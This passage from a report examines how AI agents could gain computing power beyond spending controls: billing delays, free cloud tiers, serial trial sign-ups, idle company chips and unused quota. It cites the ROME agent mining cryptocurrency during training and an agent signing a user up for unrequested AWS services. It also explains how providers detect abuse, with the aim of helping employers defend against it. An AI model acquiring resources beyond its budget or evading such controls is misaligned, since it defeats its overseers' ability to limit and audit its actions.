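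The cutoff isn't exact. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to rely on the balance as an instantaneous limit, since usage during a delay can push it below zero. In an extreme case, described in *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), a user of OpenAI's forum reported a debt more than 100 times the credit after leaving an agent running on a server. This is one person's account, from three months before OpenAI introduced hard limits.

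OpenAI turns on automatic reloading by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing. The account then buys more credit whenever the balance runs low, so a customer with a $50 balance can spend more than $50. Customers can set a monthly limit on these reloads, but manual purchases don't count towards it. The card's monthly limit covers both, so it's a sensible backstop.

A quota limits how fast an agent can use a service, and so how far it can overshoot its budget before the billing data updates. At its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2. Using all of them would cost $5 a minute at the prices assumed above, so a ten-minute delay like Google's would allow an overshoot of about $50. At the highest standard tier, the same delay would allow about $400. The overshoot could be larger, because text that the model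 rereads from a stored copy doesn't count towards the quota, and some other models have separate quotas.

A shutdown trigger stops or removes resources when costs reach a threshold. AWS offers an open-source tool that can send alerts, stop resources or delete them. Its new project limits include an optional control that shuts down the most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. Shutdowns suit runaway software but can be destructive. AWS may terminate a rented machine after saving a copy of its disks, and it can delete a customised model, which the company would have to retrain. If a project is paused and nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes its data.

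As with card limits, the agent must not be able to change these controls. It may need permission to start machines or call models, but not to edit limits, create projects or move a project to another billing account. Google Cloud deletes a project's spend caps when the project moves, so the company should let only a person move projects.

### Which card pays for computing

Companies may not use their most tightly limited agent cards to pay for computing. Ramp's agent cards still didn't support metered AI spending in July 2026, so a company that uses them has to pay metered model bills another way, probably by ordinary company card or invoice, with a much higher limit. PYMNTS reports that Ramp launched a separate product in July to track company spending on AI subscriptions and API usage.

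Some sellers let agents pay for each request as they make it. Ramp supports one protocol for this, Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol, and applies the fund's spending controls to those payments. This can limit consumption because the agent pays before it gets the service, but it works only with sellers that accept the protocol.

The firm with 40 agents should therefore count its provider accounts separately from its cards. If its model provider account has a hard limit of $10,000 a month, its monthly exposure is $90,000 instead of $80,000, plus any overshoot. If it also has a postpaid cloud account that only sends alerts, it can't calculate a maximum for that account from any card limit.

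## What can an agent obtain without paying?

An AI agent can get computing power and access to AI models without making a payment, and a spending cap doesn't limit how much it gets this way. A card's cap applies only when a merchant requests money from the issuer, which doesn't happen when an agent opens a free cloud account, uses up a free trial or runs a job on its company's own chips. An agent that had spent its entire $2,000 monthly budget could still do all three.

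### Free offers and resources already paid for

A free tier is an allowance that a provider gives customers at no charge. Trial credit is a one-off sum that new customers can spend on the provider's services. AWS gives new customers $100 of credit when they sign up and up to $100 more for trying its main services. More than 30 AWS services also have a permanent free allowance.

Other resources cost nothing extra because somebody has already paid for them. A research grant of compute gives a laboratory a block of computing time for an approved project. An agent would struggle to win a grant in secret, since an application normally names a researcher and an institution, but an agent that works for the laboratory could use hours the laboratory already holds. An agent could also use a company's unused quota. If the company has committed to pay a model provider $10,000 a month and uses only $7,000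 of it, an agent could use the other $3,000 for something else without raising the bill.

Shared hardware may be the largest of these sources. If the firm with 40 agents owns eight H100 chips that are idle 40% of the time, about 2,340 chip-hours go unused each month, worth $6,400 at October's rent of $2.74 an hour. Diverting 5% of their card budgets would get the agents less, $4,000 a month, and would leave charges that a reviewer can sample. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training on Alibaba's cloud, used chip time of this kind.

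### Accounts that agents can open

In 2026, cloud companies made it much easier for agents to open accounts. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) describes a system, then in open beta, that lets an agent create a cloud account and start a paid subscription without a person visiting a dashboard. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) describes how an agent can put a small program online in a temporary account before anyone has signed up.

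AWS has been gradually releasing a new sign-up process. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP*, explains that a coding agent can open an account after a single request from its user and receive temporary credentials directly. Ganglani says AWS asks for no card until the customer upgrades to a paid plan, but AWS says it may ask for payment details at sign-up and hold $1 for a few days to check them. It also puts customers who don't qualify for the free offer on the paid plan.

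On the free plan, the account runs until the credit is gone or six months have passed, so the credit limits the loss. But the new account starts outside the employer's AWS organisation, the group of accounts the employer manages together, so its central rules don't apply there. AWS still holds customers responsible for whatever their AI coding tools do in their projects.

An agent can open an unwanted account without being misaligned. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested. This is a single anecdote, but Posta works with this technology for a living and still wasn't sure what else the agent had touched.

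### The PurpleUrchin campaign

People were abusing free and trial cloud accounts well before agents could. Security researchers call this freejacking when the aim is to mine cryptocurrency. The best-documented case is a campaign that the security company Sysdig named PurpleUrchin.

*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) reported Sysdig's first count of a cryptomining group's accounts, with more than 30 at the code host GitHub, 2,000 at the cloud platform Heroku and 900 at the software-building service Buddy. In January 2023, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, raised the total to more than 130,000 accounts, of which 100,723 were at Heroku. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019. Some accounts also had unpaid bills, though one of the largest that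 the researchers found was only $190.

Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month and that accounts at other providers cost $7 to $10. If each of the 130,000 accounts used one month's allowance, the providers lost roughly $0.9 million to $1.4 million. Nobody measured the actual loss. Providers may have closed many accounts within days, and other accounts may have run for several months.

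The group probably earned very little of that. Sysdig estimated that earning $137 would have taken about $103,000 of GitHub's computing, or some $750 for each dollar earned. An agent that wanted cash would do far better with gift cards. If it wanted computing power instead, it could use the free GitHub machines directly, but they had two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, far too little to run a model like gpt-oss-120b.

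### Token theft in 2026

The newer free offers are more useful to an agent because many of them are for AI models. Fraudsters now sign up repeatedly with AI companies to collect free tokens, which they use or resell. Roberts (2026), in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking*, reports that the fraudsters use agents to use up an allowance in minutes, before the company's fraud staff can step in.

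Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* says that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network are linked to people opening multiple accounts. Every's interview with Stripe, *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent Native World*, puts the share at about 7%. The two figures may cover different periods or companies. Both come from Stripe, which sells fraud detection, but other companies have withdrawn their trials, which suggests that the problem is real.

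The volume of free trial abuse appears to have grown quickly. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's Radar software blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI businesses in two months, or about 69,000 per business per month. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* gives a later figure of 3.3 million risky sign-ups at eight businesses in one month, or about 410,000 each. Some of that sixfold rise may come from the later figure counting all risky sign-ups instead of only trials.

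These reports are about people who use agents as tools. None of them describes an agent that collected free accounts for its own goals.

### How much could the firm's agents collect?

How much an agent can obtain from free accounts and trials depends on the allowance per account and the number of accounts it can open. AWS's $200 allowance is a reasonable high figure for a cloud account. For AI trials, Stripe estimates that blocking 550,000 of them saved about $4.4 million in computing costs, or about $8 per trial.

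| Scenario | Accounts | Value of each | Total | H100-hours of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm opens one AWS account | 1 | $200 | $200 | 73 |
| Each of the 40 agents opens a cloud account | 40 | $200 | $8,000 | 2,920 |
| Each agent collects 75 AI trials | 3,000 | $8 | $24,000 | 8,760 |
| A campaign the size of PurpleUrchin collects AI trials | 130,000 | $8 | $1.04 million | 380,000 |

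The table assumes that every account uses its full allowance and that providers block none of them. The last column compares values only. AWS restricts free accounts, so the credit may not pay for an H100. A trial only gives access to a model, which the provider can switch off. For an agent trying to run a copy of itself out of its developer's reach, trial tokens would be much less useful than rented chips.

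The second scenario is the most plausible for a single firm, because each agent needs only one account. It would still break AWS's rules if the 40 agents count as one customer, since AWS gives each customer the credit only once. The $8,000 is a third of the $24,000 that the agents would take by diverting 5% of their card budgets for six months, and less than 2% of the full $480,000 budget for that period. The free credit also runs out, unlike the card budgets, which renew every month.

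If providers stopped nine attempts in ten, the agents would have to make 30,000 attempts to collect 3,000 free trials. That would be easy to notice on the firm's own network but hard to see from outside, because 30,000 is less than 1% of the sign-ups that Stripe blocked at eight businesses in one month.

### How providers decide who is new

Providers want to give each new customer only one allowance, so they need a way to tell whether two accounts belong to different people. An email address is weak evidence because anyone can have several. AWS's new process asks for an existing login, such as a Google or GitHub account, and confirms the email address with a code. It therefore relies partly on how carefully the other company checked its users. PurpleUrchin's operators were opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute at their peak in November 2022.

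Providers also ask for a phone number or a payment card, assuming that most people have only a few. Virtual cards weaken this assumption because a company can create a new card number whenever it likes. Lin and Wang explain that Radar can recognise virtual-card brands from the bank identification number and also checks a card's record on earlier trials. This helps the provider, but an honest firm whose agents all pay by virtual card may look riskier than an ordinary customer.

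Checking an identity document would be stronger evidence that an account holder is a distinct person. Banks do this, but few people would send a passport to try a coding tool for a week, and a provider that required one would have to store the documents safely. The check also wouldn't show whether that person or an agent used the account afterwards.

Most providers therefore look for unusual patterns as well. Radar compares device details, internet addresses and email domains with those from earlier abuse across Stripe's network. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* adds behaviour as a signal, since honest users tend to explore a product, while abusers go straight to its most valuable functions or call the API without touching the interface. An honest agent would probably behave like the abusers, because it has no reason to explore.

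### What the defences cost honest users

Lin and Wang say that Radar predicts trial abuse with 90% accuracy. If that means it correctly judges 90% of abusive sign-ups and 90% of honest ones, and one sign-up in six is abusive, then out of 6,000 sign-ups it would block 900 of the 1,000 abusive ones and 500 of the 5,000 honest ones. More than a third of the blocked sign-ups would be honest. Stripe doesn't explain how it measured accuracy, and the real share of honest sign-ups among those blocked could be much lower.

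Roberts reports that a Stripe client raised the share of its trial users who went on to pay from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 after blocking fraudulent accounts. If it lost no paying customers, it had blocked 22 of every 25 sign-ups. Some of those 22 may have been honest people who would have tried the product and decided against it, but the ratio doesn't show how many.

Withdrawing a free offer affects legitimate users as well as abusers. In April, GitHub (2026) stopped new trials of its Copilot Pro coding assistant because of abuse, and three days later it paused trials already under way. Its free version and paid plans stayed open. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, describes losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year to fraud at ChatPRD, an AI product for product managers. Abusers used some of the computing to make maps for the games Roblox and Fortnite. Vo ended free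 trials for good. In 2022, a Sysdig researcher told TechTarget that providers would respond to PurpleUrchin by charging more or removing free tiers.

Roberts also describes a possible replacement for trials, in which customers pay for AI services continuously as they use them, so an agent's budget would again limit how much the agent could use.

### What an employer can do

A company can start by listing the accounts its agents have opened, with the provider, the login, the agent and the person who can close each account. Providers usually email a code or confirmation, so the company should give its agents mailboxes the company can search. It should also keep employees' logins away from agents, because AWS's new sign-up process uses whichever Google account is already logged in.

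Stripe Projects, the system that InfoQ described, offers customers a single view of costs across several providers and a spending cap for each provider. This is useful for paid services, but a cost view would presumably show a free account as $0, and it can't include accounts that an agent opened outside Projects. The inventory therefore needs to count accounts as well as total the dollars spent.

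Cloudflare's temporary accounts need no sign-up, so they wouldn't appear in anyone's mailbox. To catch them, a company has to control which outside addresses an agent's computer can contact. An agent that reorders keyboards from Acme needs only a few sites, and the company can block the rest. An agent that looks for cheaper suppliers needs much more of the web, so the company could let it read pages freely but require a person's approval before it creates an account or uploads a program. Even where the company blocks nothing, a record of connections to cloud providers is worth keeping, as the discovery of ROME's mining showed.

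The company should set budgets for its own chips in hours as well as dollars. The software that assigns jobs to chips, called the scheduler, can record which agent started each job and refuse jobs above a quota. With a quota of 20 chip-hours a month each, the company's 40 agents could together divert at most 800 hours, worth about $2,200, instead of the 2,340 that stand idle. A reviewer could then pick a few jobs at random and ask who needed the results, as with card purchases. The company can divide its model provider's quota among agents in the same way, so that the unused $3,000 isn't open to all of them.
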